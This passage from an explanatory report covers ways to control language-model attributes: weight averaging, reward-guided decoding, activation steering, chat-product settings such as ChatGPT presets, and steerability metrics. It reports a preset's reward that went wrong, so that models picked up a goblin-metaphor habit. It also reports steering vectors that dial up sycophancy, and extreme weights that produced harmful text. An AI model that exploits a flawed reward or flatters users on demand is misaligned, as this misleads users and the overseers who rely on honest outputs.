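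*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) changed how the weights enter the reward model. PARM has some parameters specific to each attribute and blends them according to the weights. UniARM computes one set of internal features for all attributes, then scales and shifts them according to the weights. On the safety task, this raised hypervolume by 18.5% and the average weighted score by 30.2%. When a small reward model guided a larger model on the same task, the gains were 9.1% and 6.8%.

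### Cost and access

The table compares the three approaches for a number of attributes k.

| | Averaging parameters | Multiplying probabilities | Guiding with reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | k specialists | k specialists | k small reward models, or one shared |
| Models running for each response | 1 | k | The base model plus k reward models, or plus one |
| Access needed | All parameters | Next-word probabilities | Next-word probabilities |
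| Compatibility | Same design and starting point | Same vocabulary | Same vocabulary |
| Adding an attribute | Train one more specialist | Train one more specialist | Train one more reward model, or retrain the shared one |

Averaging takes the least computation to run, but each new setting of the mixing weights requires a new merged model. That is easy for one user with a fixed preference but awkward for a service whose users all choose different settings. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for both averaging and multiplying, because the specialists then differ only in their small corrections to a shared base model.

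A shared reward model saves time as the number of attributes grows. In a test by Lin and colleagues with three attributes and Llama 2 7B as the base model, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM's shared reward model and 48 seconds with GenARM's three separate ones. The reward models had only 1.1 billion parameters each.

People who use a commercial chat model through its website cannot use any of these methods, because the site provides neither the parameters nor the full list of next-word probabilities. The company that runs the model could use any of them.

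### Where mixing fails

Averaging becomes less reliable as the specialists' parameters diverge. Shi and colleagues prove that even when specialists share a starting point, the best policy for a given set of reward weights may not be any average of their parameters. Long training makes this worse if it moves each specialist's parameters further from the starting point, and some current reinforcement learning runs last thousands of steps.

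The methods differ clearly when the weights are outside the usual range. When Shi and colleagues put a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the model with averaged parameters just repeated one word. Multiplying probabilities produced fluent but much more harmful text, even though nobody had trained a harmful specialist. A product that offers such a control would therefore need to restrict the weights.

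Mixing can also miss a compromise that neither specialist produces. Adapting an example from Shi and colleagues, suppose there are four possible responses:

| Response | Brevity | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | −1 |
| Exhaustive | −1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dull | 0 | 0 |

Without a KL penalty, the brief specialist always gives the terse response and the thorough one always gives the exhaustive response. They would do the same if the compromise and the dull response swapped scores, so no mixing rule can determine from the specialists alone which of those two is better. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference model that gives every response equal probability, each specialist still gives the compromise about 0.7% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities at equal weights raises this to 98%. The penalty thus preserves information that mixing needs.

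When attributes conflict, a mixture can combine parts of two answers without making a good one. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. At equal weights, the response offers steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, then advises the user to make sure all claims are accurate and documented. It opens as if to help with fraud and then describes an honest claim, though Lin and colleagues present such responses as a successful balance. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the response is more coherent. Asked how to post a tweet that looks like it came from the president, the model guided at equal weights advises against it and suggests a parody account.

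### Comparisons with a single model

Two of the 2026 studies of single models that take weights as input also tested Rewarded Soups. Lee and colleagues measured its hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails at 8.8, higher than the single models Panacea and Rewards-in-Context but lower than their own MAESTRO at 10.6. Training its two specialists took 18.5 hours, about twice as long as training MAESTRO.

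In tests by He and colleagues, Rewarded Soups followed the order of the weights well, but its results covered a narrower range than the single model's. The average distance between results at different settings was 1.01, compared with 1.52 for the single model. A user moving a slider would see smaller changes, though in the right direction.

Bone Soups, a later averaging method, trains each specialist on a mixture of attributes instead of a single one. In Lee and colleagues' tests, one specialist gave 70% of the weight to the first attribute and 30% to the second, and the other did the reverse. A user who wants a 60/40 split needs three parts of the first specialist to one part of the second, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups on both pairs of attributes. For humour and helpfulness, the hypervolume was 5.5 for Rewarded Soups, 7.0 for Bone Soups and 8.9 for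 MAESTRO.

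## Steering a model through its internal activations

Activation steering needs only the original model and leaves its parameters unchanged, whereas mixing requires a trained specialist or reward model for each attribute. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers adjust one after another. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers per token. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which a program adds to the activations during generation to strengthen or weaken an attribute.

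### Making and adding the vector

The usual recipe runs the model on texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation with the attribute − average activation without it

new activation = activation + α × v

The number α is the steering strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for warm replies and (1, 2) for cool ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). A strength of 0.5 moves an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5), and a strength of −1 moves it to (−2, 5), away from warmth. Another method trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations and uses the direction that separates them. Both methods assume that an attribute corresponds roughly to one direction in the activations.

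Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, automate the first recipe for character traits. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process needs only a written description of the trait. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) applied it to 36 writing styles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to use or avoid each style, along with neutral questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The target model answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, a judge model discarded answers that had not followed the instructions, and the two averages were computed from the rest. The vector therefore comes from responses the model could already give when prompted.

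Steering's appeal over prompting is that its strength, α, is a number. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) compared steering with prompts that use graded phrases such as "a little bit angry" and "very angry". Nobody knows how far apart two such phrases are for a model. α can take any value, including a negative one, so it seems ready to use as a slider.

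### What happens as the strength rises

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, tested eleven language models on 12 concepts, including joy, humour and optimism. At each steering strength, α, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. As α increased, the share of continuations showing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. A slider that set α directly would have little effect at first, a large effect over a short range and almost no further effect after that. Sometimes the share didn't follow this curve, because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

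The steered models predicted ordinary web text worse as soon as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. In the paper's simplified theory, this drop in performance grows with the square of the strength near zero, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples it. At very large strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt because the model rescales its activations before using them. Once α × v is much larger than the original activation, the rescaled result is nearly the same whatever the user wrote.

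In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, trait scores generally rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. These averages cover all trials, so if they include the highest strengths, they make steering look worse than it would at a well-chosen strength.

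### Differences between traits and between prompts

In tests by Subbiah and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, formal tone, informal tone and step-by-step structure were among the ten easiest styles to steer on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten hardest. The easy styles affect the whole text fairly evenly, while rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. A fixed vector pushes every token in the same direction, so it has no obvious way to act only at line endings. Some results depended on the model. For example, emoji were easy to steer on Qwen but not on Llama.

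The researchers tuned each vector on short general questions. When they used the same vectors for summaries and emails, many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, but tweet style became stronger. A different judge scored these tasks on a different scale, which may explain part of the change.

Results also vary between prompts for a single trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a vector had a strong effect on some prompts, little effect on others and the opposite effect on some. Small changes in wording often weakened the effect. An average can hide this variation. If a vector raises warmth by 40 points on half of all prompts and lowers it by 10 on the rest, the average gain is 15 points, but a user who asks for a warmer answer gets a colder one half the time.

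Specific requests are also harder to meet. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested control of language features, sentiment and personality. Control often weakened as requests moved from what to express, to how to express it, to its concrete form in the text.

### Comparison with a written instruction

Many steering vectors are built from examples produced by prompting, so a developer could simply keep the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A judge model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. For each concept, the researchers picked the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions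 and reported results on the other half. Another language model wrote the prompts for the prompting method.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Classifier direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

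The larger model followed prompts much better but was no easier to steer with a difference of averages. The classifier direction steered worst of these methods, although it detected whether a text contained the concept almost as well as the difference of averages did. A classifier can use any difference that separates the texts, including one with little influence on what the model writes next. As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the concept became stronger and then weaker when they steered an earlier layer, but mostly kept getting stronger when they steered a later one. With every method, stronger steering made the output less relevant to the instruction.

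A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, which researchers label. AxBench took its 500 concepts from a list of such labels, many of them about particular words, so it tests attributes like warmth only indirectly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was also unfair to the autoencoders. With better selection and labelling of features, the autoencoders came close to the LoRA result, which was itself below prompting.

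Steering works better for personality traits. Bas and Novak report an average score of 90.8 for steering towards these traits and 87.9 for prompting the same model. For personas such as pirates, which depend on particular vocabulary and knowledge, steering scored 67.1 and prompting 88.7. However, in their separate test of different steering strengths, personality traits had lower peak scores than personas and formatting styles, so it is uncertain which of these categories steering handles best.

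In late 2026, steering was still much less reliable than written instructions at making models follow simple format rules. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules, such as using only lowercase letters or writing one sentence, on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Written instructions worked 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, while the best steering method worked 28% to 39% of the time. No steering method ever made a model end its response with a particular sentence.

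Cai and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' reasoning on mathematics problems, which is closer to what a length slider would do. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Change in reasoning length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0% | 50.6% |
| Written instruction | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| Classifier direction | −22.8% | 33.8% |
| Difference of averages | −19.3% | 30.6% |

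Both vectors shortened the reasoning less than the instruction did and reduced accuracy far more. Formal tests of control are meant to measure this kind of side effect. On Qwen3-8B, no vector shortened the reasoning by more than 3.2%, while the instruction shortened it by 41.5%.

### Asking for an exact amount

Even where a vector works, a user can't tell from a strength of 2 how warm the answer will be. For vectors of equal length at the same layer number, Subbiah and colleagues used a strength of 58 on Qwen and 8 on Llama. With newer methods, the user requests a score for the attribute, and the method calculates the change in activations needed to reach it.

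*Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict a response's final attribute scores from the model's activations partway through. If the target for complexity is 2 and the prediction is 3, the method changes the activations to lower the prediction, and it repeats this check as the response continues. Unlike a fixed vector, it can either raise or lower a score, and its changes should get smaller as the prediction nears the target.

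The tests used Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini and set targets for five attributes at once, each scored from 0 to 4. Among responses that had missed the target without control, the method produced an exact match in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and target. Prompting with the target scores did so in 2% to 9%. With Llama, for one set of high targets on general questions, the method matched all five scores 8% of the time, compared with 5% for prompting. The distance from the target, summed over the five attributes, fell only from 2.19 without control to 2.16 with the method.

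In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled one trait at a time, aiming for a requested average score. They trained a small network that takes a trait description and the current activation and computes how to shift that activation. They then measured the trait at 13 settings on ten questions, fitted a curve to the results and used it to choose the setting for each requested score. On Qwen3-8B, requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 gave averages of 13, 37, 56 and 81 on ten new questions. When a prompt asked the model to agree that modern architecture lacks charm, the response at 20 described the question as "a nuanced one", while the response at 80 opened with "Oh, absolutely!"

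Across seven traits and four levels, the fitted curves could reach 22 of the 28 requested scores on Llama 3.1 8B, 20 on Qwen3-8B and 14 on Gemma 3 4B. The average error on these was 4.7 to 6.2 points. For optimism, only one level could be reached on each model, perhaps because the answers were already optimistic and the method could only make them more so. The targets are averages over many answers, so the one answer a user reads may be far from the requested score.

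The calibration applies only to the model and controller that the researchers measured. A sycophancy score of 40 required a setting of 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. After the researchers trained Qwen's control network further, the setting for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Developers who offer this setting as a slider would need to recalibrate it after each update.

Plain vectors can be calibrated in the same way, and they sometimes have enough range. Using vectors made with the persona-vector prompts, Jin and colleagues reached a sycophancy score of 90 on Qwen, slightly higher than with their trained network, while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. On Llama, the plain vector reached only 64, compared with 91 for the network.

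### Several vectors at once

A user may want an answer that is both warm and informal. Suppose the vectors for warmth and informality have length 1 and are perpendicular. Adding them moves the activation by 1 in each direction and by 1.41 overall, while averaging them moves it by only 0.5 in each direction. With four perpendicular vectors, adding moves the activation by 2 overall, while averaging gives each attribute a quarter of its original strength. Adding therefore risks damaging the text, and averaging weakens the attributes. If the vectors for warmth and informality are instead 60 degrees apart, one unit of warmth also adds half a unit of informality.

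Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining two style vectors, counting text as coherent if it scored at least 75. The table shows how far the average style score fell, in points out of 100, compared with using each vector alone.

| Method | Loss of style, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Loss of style, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 29 | 37 | 16 | 56 |
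| Add at different layers | 27 | 41 | 19 | 48 |
| Average at individually tuned strengths | 30 | 48 | 20 | 65 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40 | 97 | 26 | 95 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20 | 76 | 23 | 88 |

Only the equal-length averages kept the text coherent, and even they lost at least 20 points on style. With four vectors, most methods left little or no trace of the requested styles. Text from the equal-length averages became more coherent with more vectors, probably because each vector then had less effect. A higher overall strength might restore the styles, but it would need retuning for each number of vectors.

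Some results are better. *SYNC* (2026) cites a 2024 study, limited to pairs of vectors, in which adding them preserved several behaviours and improved individual scores. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead applies vectors in sequence, because one vector's shift can distort the activations that the next was made for. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) steers only selected tokens. In the five-attribute tests described above, this method matched all the targets in 5% to 19% of cases.

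### Who can use it

Adding a vector takes very little computation, and one copy of a model can serve users with different settings. But, as with mixing, users of closed models can't add vectors themselves, in this case because they can't access the activations. Subbiah and colleagues could therefore test only open models, and they don't know whether their findings apply to much larger ones.

A provider can still offer its users sliders. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerable Chatbots, a research system that uses vectors prepared in advance to offer sliders for preferences such as budget or luxury. Users can adjust only the attributes for which the provider has made a vector, and only within the range the provider allows.

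## Instructions, presets and settings in chat products

Most people use chat models through a commercial product, where they can write instructions, choose from menus and change a few settings. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer different menus, but all three let users save instructions in plain text.

### The controls in ChatGPT

The simplest control is a request in a message, such as "answer in two sentences", which normally lasts for that conversation. To avoid repeating the request, users can save it as a custom instruction. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these apply to all chats and can be up to 1,500 characters long on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. That is long enough to include conditions that fixed weights can't express, such as "keep answers short, but never leave out a drug interaction". In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, a short preamble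 of this kind won 68% of comparisons.

ChatGPT also remembers details from earlier conversations. In June 2026 it began updating these memories automatically, first for paying users in the United States, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A preference mentioned once may therefore affect answers months later. Users can correct or delete memories, or turn memory off. Since May 2026, they have also been able to see which memories, past chats and custom instructions contributed to a response, although OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

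A preset changes several attributes at once. ChatGPT has a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The choice applies to all chats, but not to everything ChatGPT writes. OpenAI says that if someone who has chosen Friendly asks for Python code or a draft email, the result follows the request and its context instead of the preset. OpenAI also says that presets don't change the model's abilities or safety rules, but that claim needs to be tested separately.

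On 19 December 2025, OpenAI added Characteristics, a group of separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users can set each one to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* noted that some users were then complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2.

Each setting changes replies only modestly. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, setting warmth to "Less" makes the tone more neutral but keeps replies as long and complete. Setting emoji to "More" increases their use slightly, and "Less" still allows a few in chatty replies, so a user who wants none has to write an instruction.

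In December 2026, OpenAI still offered the same four controls, with the same three steps. None of them sets response length. In November 2025, OpenAI had said it was testing controls for how concise, warm and easy to scan responses were, but the release did not include one for conciseness. A user who wants shorter answers can choose the Efficient preset, which also makes the tone plainer, or write an instruction asking for them.

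### Which control prevails

OpenAI has published no complete ranking of these controls. Its help pages settle some conflicts and leave others open.

| Control in ChatGPT | How long it lasts | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a message | The conversation | Can change or hide a preset's style |
| Custom instructions | All chats, until edited | Work alongside presets, in no stated order |
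| Memory | Across chats, until updated or deleted | Can override a preset or weaken its style |
| Preset | All chats, until changed | Can give way to messages and memory |
| Characteristics | The current chat and new ones, until changed | Work alongside the other settings, in no stated order |
| Thinking level | Until changed, or until a usage limit forces a switch | Requests in a message don't change it |

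A user who chooses Friendly may get a drier style than expected because ChatGPT saved their earlier request for serious, professional replies as a memory, which they have since forgotten. OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify what happens when a custom instruction forbids emoji but the emoji setting is on More.

OpenAI's pages also conflict on when changes to custom instructions take effect. According to the release notes, changes have applied to existing conversations since 7 November 2025. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026), a guide from the following April, says they apply to new conversations.

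### Claude, Gemini and Mistral

Anthropic has moved away from presets. Its *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* lists account-wide preferences, instructions for a single project, and styles, which set tone and format. The styles menu included Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and users could make their own from a description or a writing sample.

In 2026, Anthropic announced that it was removing the menu and those three presets. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, users' own styles become skills, which are saved instructions that a user calls up by typing a command such as "/concise-pirate-style". Anthropic suggests that people who don't want to use skills put the same preferences in their account-wide instructions. Anthropic explains where each kind of instruction applies, but not which takes precedence when they conflict.

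Google's Gemini stores standing requests and facts about the user. Users can add these in the settings or by asking Gemini to remember them during a chat. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car." Gemini can also draw on past chats and other Google apps if the user allows it.

In Work, an assistant from the French company Mistral AI, users can choose a tone and write instructions. According to the company's *Set custom instructions*, Work adds these to the model's context for every task, and an active skill overrides them.

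### How a setting reaches the model

Many settings seem to reach the model as text. Chat products usually put a system prompt, hidden from the user, before the conversation. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities*, a November 2025 news article, reports that each preset adds different instructions to this prompt. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes a line from the prompt for Nerdy, a preset OpenAI has since withdrawn, telling the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Anthropic's skills also appear to take up space in the prompt, because after the move from styles to skills, the company disables any skills beyond 30 to keep the prompt from growing too long.

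OpenAI has not published how Characteristics work. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that they are likely an extension of custom instructions. If so, choosing "More warmth" would add a sentence or two to the prompt. A similar menu could also be implemented with steering vectors, and the public documentation doesn't rule that out.

Instructions and presets work partly through their text and partly because developers train models to respond to it. OpenAI uses information from people's custom instructions, unless they opt out, to teach its models to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it". It also trained its models with rewards for the presets, and one of those rewards went wrong.

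Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit largely to training for the Nerdy style, in which OpenAI unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response in other styles.

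The habit also spread to people who had never chosen Nerdy. According to OpenAI, later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially if that training reuses earlier outputs. All the presets run on a shared model, so a reward meant for Nerdy users also changed other people's answers. OpenAI withdrew the preset on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default style.

The default also changes. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with a "Personality System Prompt Update". The More and Less settings are relative to the default, so their results may have shifted too. OpenAI did not say whether it had adjusted them.

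### Instructions with different authority

A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any web pages it reads as one sequence of tokens, so it has to learn from training which instructions take priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described one method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of authority, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one.

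OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, ranks instructions by priority. The main levels, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer and user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, adds that within a level, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones and later ones over earlier ones. If custom instructions count as user instructions, a new request for a table should override a saved instruction to avoid tables. Developers rank above users, so a company that builds a customer-service chatbot can fix the tone or length of its replies and prevent customers from changing it.

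Defaults sit below the user's level, so a user can override them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for a roast, which the model should generally provide even though it should not be abusive by default. A smaller set of hard rules stays fixed, so the model should not help make a bomb even if a user or developer instructs it to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion, which helps only as far as safety allows.

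Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses that deploy Claude can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it within what the business allows. For example, users can ask for blunt feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

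These rules matter most for caution, which none of ChatGPT's Characteristics settings covers. A nurse who wants fewer warnings about a drug can say so in a custom instruction, and the model may drop warnings that are only defaults. Other limits depend on the account. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has used signals such as the times of day a user is active to estimate whether they are under 18, and has applied extra safeguards if so. Adults it misclassifies have to verify their age, for example with a selfie. OpenAI can also change the default for everyone, as it did in March 2026, when an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats.

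### Thinking level, effort and verbosity

ChatGPT's thinking level sets how much computation goes into an answer. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have chosen it with a slider. According to Android Authority, the slider has five positions, Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. The last two require a more expensive plan than Plus. OpenAI says that typing "think harder" doesn't change the setting, so the setting presumably works outside the prompt, unlike a preset.

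The amount of thinking at a named level can change even if the user doesn't change the setting. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Light and Standard because users preferred faster responses. It also reduced Extended by mistake and restored it on 4 February. In June, it removed Light and renamed Standard to Medium and Extended to High. OpenAI says thinking times are not directly comparable across models.

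OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that a higher thinking level gives the model more time to produce a more comprehensive answer in the same tone. Someone who wants a carefully considered answer in two sentences therefore needs to choose a high thinking level and also ask for brevity in the prompt.

Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can set effort and length separately. OpenAI introduced a verbosity parameter with low, medium and high settings alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. An explicit request in the prompt took priority over this parameter, so a request for five paragraphs should still produce five, though the paragraphs could be longer or shorter depending on the setting. Anthropic and Google also offer developers effort settings.

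The researcher Sebastian Raschka counted 72 configurations of GPT-5.6 across OpenAI's Work and Codex products, each of which offers three models, six effort levels and two speeds. He asks whether a small model at high effort is a better default than a large one at low effort, which users can't tell from the names of the settings.

### Why three steps instead of a scale

The TechRadar article *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* criticized Characteristics for offering three options instead of the sliders the reviewer wanted. OpenAI has not explained why it chose this design.

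If the settings reach the model as text, every step needs its own wording, and three steps require only two extra instructions per characteristic. Having only three steps also keeps testing manageable. Seven base styles and four characteristics with three steps each already make 567 combinations, while scales from 0 to 10 would make more than 100,000. A finer scale would also be hard to get right, because a user could reasonably expect 7 to be warmer than 6 on every question and to mean the same thing after the next update.

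Wording can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also uses steps where a numerical setting reportedly exists. Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* gives the internal values behind the 2025 thinking levels as 5 for Light, 18 for Standard, 64 for Extended and 200 for Heavy, with each level three to four times the one below. OpenAI could presumably have offered a continuous control instead of named levels.

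The most likely reason for that choice is simplicity. When OpenAI expanded its presets in November 2025, The Independent quoted the company as saying that they reflected how people "naturally steer the model" and made choosing "quick and intuitive". That is a reason to offer presets, but it would apply equally well to a menu with three steps.

### How many people use these settings

The few public usage figures each cover a single option. Nerdy's 2.5% is a share of responses, so it could represent many occasional users or a few heavy ones. TheWinCentral reports that fewer than 1% of paid subscribers used the Light thinking level before OpenAI removed it. But only Pro subscribers could choose it when it was introduced, so the low figure may partly reflect limited access.

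The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that users largely ignored ChatGPT's earlier menu for switching models, and expresses doubt that effort controls help people use AI better. No public figures appear to exist on how many people have changed a Characteristic or written a custom instruction, or on how long they keep one. Product changes are weak evidence of how much people use these settings. Anthropic removed its style menu, which might suggest low use. OpenAI more than tripled the space for custom instructions on most paid plans in July 2026, which suggests that at least some people were running out of room.

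## Whether the output changes as requested

A control is useful only if the response changes in the way its label promises. Suppose a user asks a chat model to make a paragraph harder to read and mentions nothing else. The new version may be only slightly harder, or it may be hard enough but also stiff and formal. The first fault is miscalibration, which means too much or too little change in the attribute the user asked to change. The second is a side effect, a change in an attribute the user left alone. (People can also find it hard to state their goal, which is a separate problem.)

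### Measuring the miss

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, score a text from 0 to 1 on each attribute and treat the scores as coordinates. The original text, or source, is one point, the goal is the point the user wants to reach, and the output is the point where the model's version lands. Write d for the goal minus the source, and m for the goal minus the output. The measures are then:

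steering error = ‖m‖

miscalibration = |m · d| / ‖d‖²

side-effect score = ‖m − (m · d / ‖d‖²) d‖ / ‖output − source‖

The double bars mean straight-line length, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Steering error is the distance between the output and the goal. The other two measures split that gap into a part along the line from source to goal and a part at right angles to it. Chang and colleagues divide the first part by the distance the user requested, and the second, which they call orthogonality, by the distance the text moved.

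Suppose reading difficulty and formality both start at 0.4, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 and formality unchanged. The output scores 0.6 on both. It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The text moved 0.2 on each attribute, a total distance of about 0.28. The side-effect score is the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance, 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. Other outputs for the same request would score as follows.

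| Output (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.41, 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 0.4, 0.4 (unchanged) | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike hypervolume, steering error compares each output with its own request. The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. It measures the direction of the change, not its size, so the nearly unchanged text in the fourth row gets the worst score in the table.

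The score can also be high when no unrequested attribute has changed. If the user wants both attributes to rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and only difficulty does, the text has moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction and again scores 0.71. So when a request names several attributes, the score mixes side effects with uneven changes in the requested attributes.

### A test with 2,048 rewriting requests

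Chang and colleagues tested models on rewriting 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps. They used formulas to score four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They set each scale from 0 to 1 using the range of the source texts, so a length of 0 means 78 words and a length of 1 means 1,509. They gave each text 32 goals, each of which changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7. A template turned each goal into a request such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", followed by an instruction to change nothing else.

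The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model in the test, compared with 0.770 for picking random levels of each attribute. When a request calls for three changes of 0.4 each, returning the source untouched gives an error of about 0.69. The model clearly responded to the requests, but its output usually ended up far from the goal. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429.

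Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side-effect scores hardly improved with size. The best median was 0.718, again from Llama 3.3 70B, which is equivalent to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Some of that angle must come from changing some of the three requested attributes more fully than others, but the published medians don't show how much.

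Side effects are clearer when a request is to change reading difficulty but not formality. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Difficulty and formality usually rise together in writing, and the model did worse when asked to raise one and lower the other. Its median error was 0.404 for requests such as "harder to read and more formal" and 0.535 for requests such as "harder to read and less formal". GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

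By design, the test gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. It is therefore a good check on whether a model can serve unusual users, but it probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary requests.

### Prompting, repeated attempts and training

Rewording the request affected how far the output moved more than which direction it moved in. With Llama 3.1 8B, removing the instruction to change nothing else and adding specific editing advice lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction had apparently made the model change the text too little. Side effects remained severe with every wording.

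Generating several responses and keeping the one closest to the goal, known as best-of-N sampling, worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any tested model achieved with a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites but rarely did so on its first attempt. Doubling the number of attempts never cut the error by more than 0.031, so further improvement soon requires many more attempts. The method also requires a program that can score every attempt.

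Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low steering error. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on new texts.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
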